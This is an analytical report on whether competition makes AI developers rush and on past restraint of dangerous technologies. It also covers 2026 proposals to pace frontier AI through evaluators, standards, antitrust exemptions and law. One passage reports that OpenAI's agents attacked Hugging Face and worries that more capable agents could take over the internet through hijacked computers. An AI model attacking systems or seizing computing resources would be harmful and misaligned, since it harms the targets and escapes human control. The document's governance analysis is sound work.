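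Some large companies have declined to compete for the lead. Siegler reports that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon are publicly comfortable with letting others lead at the frontier. Both companies have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they gain whichever of the two wins. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, they have low enmity, meaning that they lose little if another developer wins. This suggests that a company's pace depends on how much it would lose by coming second, as well as on whether it has rivals. But Microsoft and Amazon may also be comfortable because neither is close to leading.

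### What a developer would do without rivals

All the developers in these cases had rivals throughout. Competition may have led some of them to rush, or they may have done so for the money, the science or the cures. Those that stopped may have done so despite their rivals, or because they expected their rivals to stop too.

Before the present race began, Google may have been the closest example of an AI developer without rivals, and it seems to have moved slowly until close competitors appeared. Siegler recalls that Google had developed the technology underlying language models and should have had a lead of years, yet others caught it "flat-footed". Hassabis said at Davos that regaining the lead had required bringing back intensity and a "startup mentality", and that Google was getting used to putting its models into products more and more quickly.

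However, this comparison is about speed, and a faster company is not necessarily more careless. Google may also have held back in the early years to protect its existing business, or because it underestimated what people would do with a chatbot. And the technology improved between the two periods, so Google would probably have released more products in the later one even without competitors.

Better evidence could come from surprise launches. When one company releases a strong model without warning, its competitors have models waiting for release. Researchers could record how long each of those models spent in safety testing and which planned tests the company dropped, then compare the results with the same company's models from quieter months. If competition affects safety testing, companies should test less after a surprise launch. The study would need the start and end dates of tests,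 which companies could give to an auditor without revealing how their models work.

A pause by a leading developer offers the opposite test, since the pressure on its competitors should fall while it lasts. OpenAI's pauses are a poor test because the incidents that caused them also alarmed its competitors. A pause for an unrelated reason, such as a fire in a data centre, would be more informative.

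Researchers could also compare projects within a single company, as Hill and Stein compared popular and obscure proteins studied by the same scientists. A developer may have several close competitors for its general chatbot and none for its specialised scientific model. If the same staff, under the same written policy, checked the chatbot less thoroughly than its dangers warranted, competition would be a likely cause, though the chatbot's larger revenue would be another.

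Internal records would be the most direct evidence. Minutes might show that a company brought a launch forward by two weeks when a competitor announced a date, then released the model over its safety team's objections and before the team had finished its tests. They might equally show that managers overruled the sales department and waited. Either would be better evidence than an executive's public remarks, particularly if an investigator could see the records for every release over several years, not only those that a whistleblower or a press office had chosen.

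## Historical attempts to give up or slow a technology

The AI developers that paused in 2026 did so for weeks and meant to resume, whereas Joy wanted people to leave some technologies undeveloped permanently. Within about a year, some critics responded that he had overlooked how society already restrains technology, and others that nobody could enforce his proposal.

### The replies to Joy

According to Brown and Duguid, Joy based his forecast on technology alone and left out the courts, regulators, protesters and customers who usually change its course. They cited the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that a uranium plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century. The country ended up with about 100, after technical problems, protests, new regulations and opposition from coal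 and gas producers.

Brown and Duguid's more recent example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Campaigners in Europe then fought it through courts and parliaments, and some farmers pulled up crops they feared they could not sell. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops. Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter of the technology who had concluded that food biotechnology was dead.

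He was wrong about the United States, where genetically modified varieties now cover more than 90 per cent of maize and soybean fields. The public can evidently stop a product in one place while it spreads in another. That protects shoppers who dislike the product, but it would not contain an organism that could spread from any country to all the others.

Brown and Duguid separately answered Joy's concern about self-replication by arguing that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they did when sanitation reduced the spread of disease. They also thought that laboratories watch one another closely enough to discourage and trace a release. They did not think these protections would be enough without new institutions, and they hoped that warnings like Joy's would prove false because people acted on them. They therefore disagreed with him less than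 it first appears. Their doubts about intelligent robots are less convincing now because they rested partly on the inability of computers to hold a conversation, which computers can now do.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted the dangers Joy described, and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, but he rejected Joy's remedy in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that nanotechnology results from many separate efforts to make things smaller, so no one could cancel it as a single project, and that the methods that could produce a deadly pathogen also produce medicines. Banning a whole field, he argued, would push it underground and leave the expertise to "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists.

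Kurzweil preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment. One proposed guideline would allow engineers to work on nanotechnology but not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Another would require any self-copying machine to fetch its instructions from a secure central server. In a letter to Wired, he added that such limits would not solve the problem but would give people more time to develop defences.

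As evidence for the defences, he cited computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to something deadly. But antivirus software improved because its makers could study thousands of attacks, and nobody could learn this way from a catastrophe that left few survivors.

Another reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, doubts that anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group, because nuclear weapons spread even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

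### The atomic bomb

The United States started its atomic bomb programme out of fear that Germany would build one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos late in 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its effort, but his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists at Los Alamos tested their first bomb in July.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany, its main rival, was defeated. This is close to the comparison missing for AI, in which a developer loses its main rival, although the United States was still at war with Japan. Joy recounts that when some physicists suggested stopping, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the laboratory, argued that the new United Nations should know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy thought it more likely that the project continued because of its momentum, with the test so near.

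In March 1946, an American group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that, to control atomic weapons, an international agency should own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant outside the agency would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no country could veto, and under his plan the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

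The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed before controls were set up, the opposite of Baruch's order. Under Baruch's order, it would have had to open its mines and laboratories while only the United States had the bomb. The United States, for its part, would have given up its lead under the Soviet order before it could check what anyone else was doing. Each government could have rejected the other's order for these reasons even if both preferred a world without atomic weapons.

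Stalin probably did not prefer such a world. His own bomb programme was already under way, and the historian Richard Rhodes, whom Joy quotes, thought Stalin's government would almost certainly have refused even without Baruch's punishments. A United Nations commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and American aircraft detected the fallout within days, so difficulty in detecting the technology was not why the agreement failed.

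### Biological weapons

Joy's main example of success was the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Richard Nixon announced it on 25 November 1969 in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*. The United States would renounce lethal biological weapons and all other methods of biological warfare, and limit its research to defence. Nixon's reason was that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics.

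Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the US biological weapons programme as having finally reached fruition after 25 years, yet the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years. The armed forces, however, do not seem to have been strongly attached to the weapons. Summaries of declassified papers in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, had recommended the review that led to the decision to give them up.

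*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon's secret order to officials, kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation even as he gave up biological ones. This suggests that he gave up biological weapons largely because he thought they added little to the chemical and nuclear weapons the country already had. The order also told the Central Intelligence Agency to keep watching other countries' programmes, so that restraint would not leave the United States open to surprise.

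A reliable treaty was harder to achieve. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, and the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated a text that left out on-site verification and a ban on research, both of which were in the British draft. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975, as the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts.

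The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention while massively expanding its own biological weapons programme, which became the largest in history and continued under Russia at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that the Soviet government had earlier joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of biological weapons, but interpreted it as a promise not to use them first and kept developing them. The 1972 convention did not allow such a narrow reading, because it also prohibited development and production.

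Outsiders had clues to the Soviet violation but no right to inspect. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Proof came mainly from scientists who defected, beginning in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992, after the violation had gone on for about two decades.

American deception may have enlarged the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports on a history of the programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that American intelligence had spread false stories that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. Soviet leaders appear to have believed the stories and increased anthrax production in response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops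 gets no benefit from its example until its rival notices. Here, the United States stopped but apparently persuaded the Soviet Union that it hadn't. The Soviet Union had also made accusations hard to take seriously. Leitenberg's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014) describes a Soviet campaign, begun in 1949, that falsely claimed the United States was using biological weapons around the world.

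Joy praised the American decision to give up biological weapons because it was unilateral and had no preconditions. The Soviet violation does not change that, though it may weaken his example in other ways. As far as anyone has shown, the United States did not resume making these weapons, even after it learned of the violation. A state can therefore decline to match a rival, at least when it has other weapons and doubts the usefulness of the ones it gives up.

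The convention is a much worse model for the agreement Joy needed. He thought that a single failure to contain a self-replicating technology could endanger everyone, so an agreement that the largest producer secretly broke for 20 years would not have been enough. He also hoped to build on work on verifying the convention, but the convention had no verification system, and negotiations to add one were unfinished when he wrote. It may still have done some good by giving other governments a reason not to start weapons programs, though their restraint is hard to distinguish from lack of interest.

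The case also counts against part of Kurzweil's argument. A ban did drive the work underground, as he predicted, but into a government's laboratories instead of a terrorist's. The ban was already narrow, leaving microbiology, medicine and defensive research legal, and those legal activities made the forbidden work easier to conceal. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive methods where defence required it, and an inspector might struggle to tell such research from the early stages of making a weapon. Fine-grained relinquishment gives up less than a broad ban, but it can be harder to check.

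### Recombinant DNA

In 1973, biologists worked out how to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium able to live in the human gut might acquire genes that cause cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking laboratories everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the danger better. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the development of the method and were among the people best placed to get ahead by using it.

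As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied with the 1974 call for a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as experience made the hazards look smaller.

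The pause lasted about seven months, from the letter to the conference. It covered a few kinds of experiment and applied to competitors at the same time, so nobody who obeyed it fell far behind. Scientists wanted credit for discoveries, but the work had not yet produced anything to sell, so no patients were waiting for a drug and no company depended on the work for income.

The rules became harder to follow when research was close to yielding a product. In 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved. The group destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the public learned of the violation only months later. The rules still had some force, because a laboratory that lost its federal funding would have struggled to continue.

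Asilomar fits Kurzweil's recommendation well, because scientists gave up a narrow set of experiments for a limited time and used that time to develop safeguards. It also fits Brown and Duguid's view that a technology can develop alongside institutions that control it. But it was not relinquishment in Joy's sense, since its purpose was to make the research safe enough to continue. The absence of disasters also does not show that the precautions prevented any, because the original fears may have been exaggerated.

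### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that the resulting children can pass on. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The medical case was weak, because clinics could already wash the sperm of a father with HIV to avoid infecting his child. A third child was born the following year. In December 2019, a Chinese court found that He had acted in pursuit of fame and profit and sentenced him to three years in prison. If the court was right about fame, the case is a good example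 of Joy's competitive need to know, without demand from an army or a large market.

Brown and Duguid had expected scientists to restrain each other by monitoring one another's work. Several American scientists knew of He's plans, or of the pregnancy, months before the announcement. Some advised him against it, but none told the public. Monitoring is a weak safeguard if scientists who notice a problem do not know whom to tell, or think reporting it is someone else's job. An edited child also looks like any other, so He might have hidden the experiment for years if he had wanted secrecy more than recognition.

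The response after the births was stronger. In March 2019, Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a global moratorium on using the technique in pregnancies, 45 years after his letter on recombinant DNA. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. No other group had publicly claimed such a birth by the end of 2025.

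Few parents would gain much from embryo editing for now, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose one without it. The restraint has therefore not yet been tested against strong demand. Demand could grow if editing became safe enough to reduce the risk of common diseases or to give children traits their parents wanted, and by 2025 investors had begun funding companies that hoped to make it safe.

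### Technologies that leave no trace

These four cases are famous partly because something happened in them. A technology that people quietly decided against leaves no explosion, scandal or court case, and may not even have a name. If people forgo half of all dangerous technologies, but historians notice every one that people build and only one in five that they forgo, the record would suggest that people forgo only one in six.

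*The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes candidate cases of restraint. His list has about 160, including a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which its designer never got to build, and radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

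The list also includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered. Ten countries have built such weapons, so 21 to 28 stopped short. This record counts against the view that the bomb's spread was unstoppable. But it would offer little reassurance about a technology that is dangerous if even one careless country develops it, because small chances of failure add up across many countries, as they did across the 100 laboratories in the earlier example.

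A list of 160 candidates cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a matching count of the technologies that people went on to develop. Maas says that many of the cases need further analysis, and some look doubtful as examples of restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries may explain much of it. Other projects ended because they cost too much or because officials quarrelled. But Maas says historians can also make the opposite mistake of assuming in hindsight that any abandoned technology was unworkable.

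AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which people had a large, concrete incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or risks to others. By October 2023, *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed only three such cases that the group had investigated, and a larger number that it had not, including human genetic engineering.

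People have tried to give up or slow geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Yet climate scientists and campaigners have largely prevented even small experiments. Individual scientists had great influence. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

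Restraint can also sustain itself. American nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition began to reduce construction in about 1970. Builders then had fewer chances to learn how to make plants cheaper and safer, which left the technology less attractive. Regulators also tend to delay, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something useful. Both effects can prolong restraint whether or not it is wise. AI Impacts thinks that limits on nuclear power have sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year, and that testing COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought them into use more than a month sooner.

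The group's main doubt about its cases is whether anyone was really tempted. A cooler planet would be worth trillions to humanity, but no company could charge everyone for it. A vaccine maker that saved thousands of lives by finishing a month earlier might not have sold many more doses. If nobody could have profited from these benefits, their size is weak evidence of how much temptation people resisted.

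### Where restraint held

| | Who wanted it | Who competed | What restrained them | How visible a violation was | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb** | Governments | The United States and Germany, then the Soviet Union | No agreement that both sides accepted | High, because of large plants and tests | It did not begin between the main rivals |
| **Biological weapons** | Some armed forces | The United States and the Soviet Union | Doubts about their usefulness, then a treaty | Low | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union never stopped |
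| **Recombinant DNA** | Biologists, later drug companies | Laboratories seeking credit | Leading scientists, then a funder's rules | Moderate | About seven months, followed by safety rules |
| **Edited embryos** | A few scientists and parents | Scientists hoping to be first | Professional norms and national laws | Low | Until 2018, then again with tougher laws |

Ease of monitoring does not explain which technologies states agreed to give up. The atomic bomb was the easiest of the four to monitor, yet the two rival governments could not agree to renounce it. Biological weapons were among the hardest, and the same governments signed a ban within a few years of Britain proposing one. States may find it easiest to renounce weapons they consider dispensable or expect to keep in secret. If so, a long list of treaties would overstate governments' capacity for restraint.

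Weak consumer demand fits the successes better. When restraint held in biology, hardly anyone had to give up a product they already used. The laboratories that paused in 1974 had no customers, and most parents who might want an edited embryo have an alternative. Demand for electricity is strong, but Italians who voted against nuclear plants could still get it from other sources. The important condition seems to be that few people would miss the technology, either because it has no buyers or because something else meets the need.

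This also helps explain the limits of the public resistance that Brown and Duguid described. European shoppers could refuse modified food because shops also sold ordinary food. TikTok users who would have liked the app to disappear still had to be paid to stop using it, because no substitute gave them what their friends were getting there. Once people organise their lives or businesses around a technology, each of them would lose something from a ban, whatever they think of the technology as a whole.

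But weak consumer demand is not enough by itself to stop or slow a technology. The Soviet biological weapons programme had no consumers, but the government wanted it and could fund it indefinitely. There are also too few cases to separate the effect of weak demand from that of other conditions that often accompanied it. Most of the technologies that people held back were at an early stage, and a few scientists, funders or officials could stop much of the work. Maas similarly finds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges that these conditions are absent or weaker for AI, which earns money at each stage of its development. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas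 a nuclear power station is easy to recognise.

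## Coordination among AI developers

Only a few companies train the most capable AI systems, so their staff have unusual influence over the pace of development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public request for the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

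The signatories argued that AI companies may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the means to slow down to be in place before anyone needed them, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Their signatures did not commit their companies to anything, and in personal comments signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the statement, writing that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved, while Christian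 Ryan of Anthropic considered American government support essential.

Schulman also signed to help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. If the companies are in a coordination game, a list of senior signatories could make each a little more confident that the others would hold back. But signing required little sacrifice. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints that quickly followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. That complaint doesn't account for what a company loses by stopping alone. It is fairer when applied to tools such as tests and inspection methods, which a company can design without falling behind.

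### Amodei's plan and what came of it

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help to overcome legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones.

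Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

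Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, while Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Zuckerberg implied that no general slowdown was needed. Altman was the only one of the four to promise specific action.

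By early December, Anthropic had admitted evaluators from one outside group, but the companies had announced no joint limit on speed. Anthropic had also slowed down on its own. It delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

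Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) contrasts the delay with Google's release of four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. However, Google released them before Anthropic announced the delay, so the releases don't show how Google will respond to it.

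Delay also postpones the cures that Amodei expects from AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in about 6 million more deaths.

The same arithmetic shows how much a delay would have to achieve to be worth that cost. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the probability by more than

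6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

If the worst plausible accident would kill 10 million people, the delay would have to reduce its probability by 60 percentage points. People who disagree about delay may therefore mainly disagree about how bad an accident could be or whether developers would use the time well. Doctors and biologists could still use existing models during a slowdown, which reduces the harm from delay, but Amodei's largest hopes depend on more capable models than today's.

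### Promises to stop if others do

Companies and governments have tried or proposed several ways to hold developers to a common pace.

| | Who acts | What triggers a slowdown | What rivals can see | What happens to a company that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional pledge** | Each company | Proof that rivals have slowed | Whatever each company discloses | Rivals may speed up again |
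| **Embedded evaluators** | Outsiders working inside the company | Nothing automatic | Published findings, with some redactions | Bad publicity |
| **Standards body** | Whoever writes and applies the standard | A result the standard does not allow | Whether a model meets the standard | It loses approval, which matters if others require it |
| **White House Accord** | Each company, its auditor and its board | Nothing automatic | Whatever companies choose to share | No penalty |
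| **Binding law** | A legislature and a regulator | A condition set in the law | Public reports and orders | Fines or an order to stop |

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). People could disagree about which rivals fit that description.

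If every company promises to stop only once it has proof that the others have stopped, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises. A 2023 open letter asking all developers to pause for six months received tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. According to Felstead, this was because each company doubted that the others would follow.

If AI developers agree on a shared trigger for pausing, they don't have to decide who stops first. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme works only if developers trust each other's test results.

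### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could give AI developers reason to trust one another, because they can watch a model's training and question staff as well as test the finished product. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

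Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but argues that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. This is a real difficulty, since knowledge of how one company trains its models would be valuable to the others. But as Reuters reports, the same information can be important for judging a model's risks.

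OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors in October. It had just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Even if OpenAI was right about the dismissals, evaluators will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

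Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they examine. Anthropic pays for the work of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has had a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Neither connection shows that an evaluator has been lenient, but the New York garages show that inspectors can be lenient when they depend on the people they inspect.

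Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects that banks take supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which matters to a company that markets itself as careful, but it cannot stop a training run. Evaluators are therefore more useful for showing whether a company has kept to a slower pace than for making it do so.

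### Standards and the White House Accord

Hassabis has proposed a standards body for AI. Common standards could specify which capabilities developers must test, how they must test them and which results require a pause. A pass would then mean the same thing at different companies. Losing the body's approval would be a serious penalty only if customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with companies without it.

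Companies can also use a standards body to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, American manufacturers of steel electrical conduit filled a standards association's meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit, which kept it out of an influential safety code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the manufacturers from competition law. If the leading AI companies wrote the standards for frontier models, they could similarly favour tests that suited their own methods.

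The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The companies also took a modest step towards common standards and best practices by promising to meet to set them.

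Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass their audits while testing for different dangers. The Accord also sets no limit on capability or speed, which may be why even Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". It says that governments might later turn its provisions into law. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

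### When rivals may not agree on a pace

Competing companies could sign a contract to slow down together, but this might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, which is called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the motive, usually including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead thinks a court might condemn a joint pause outright because it is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

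Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. A judge might rule differently if the danger were a catastrophe that threatened millions of strangers. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal regulators choose not to.

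The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides on its own to stop under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause effective also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

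*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests a safer kind of cooperation in which companies invest in safety research together but each sets its own timetable. This could make their products safer, but it would not stop the companies from racing.

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason, but guidance would not bind the courts or prevent private lawsuits. Congress could grant an exemption, and Amodei has suggested government mediation or waivers of competition law. Congress could also require the pause, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Companies may generally lobby together for such a law without breaking the Sherman Act.

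Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that slow down together could each spend less on research and keep selling their current products without worrying that a rival would soon make them obsolete. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. Even if Amodei is sincere, a slowdown could make his company richer. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced its delay and its proposals for a law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though share prices move for many reasons.

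Amodei replied to a similar charge in August. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, often by exempting companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level. In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, the writer, apparently Amodei again, argues that pacing only the very best models would help challengers catch up.

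This answer works well for small companies, but poorly for a challenger that reaches the limit just as it becomes a threat to the leaders. It also doesn't help customers if the leaders compete less with each other. A narrow exemption could reduce that problem if it covered shared tests and an agreed trigger, but not prices, customers or ordinary release dates, and if it required officials to attend the discussions. Felstead wants clearer legal protection for cooperation on safety, but also opposes a general exemption.

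### Binding law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a proposed federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that companies could not pass without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gives no figures for these thresholds.

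He also proposed a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency required it, before using the model to develop its successor. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

An invented example shows how a fixed wait limits AI that speeds up its own development. Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next one, to 60 days, then 30, then 15. However many models follow, they all arrive within 240 days. If the company has to wait *W* days before each new model can start on its successor, model number *n* arrives on day

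240(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + *W*(*n* − 1).

| Waiting period | New models in the first year |
|---|---|
| **None** | No limit |
| **14 days** | 9 |
| **60 days** | 3 |
| **90 days** | 2 |

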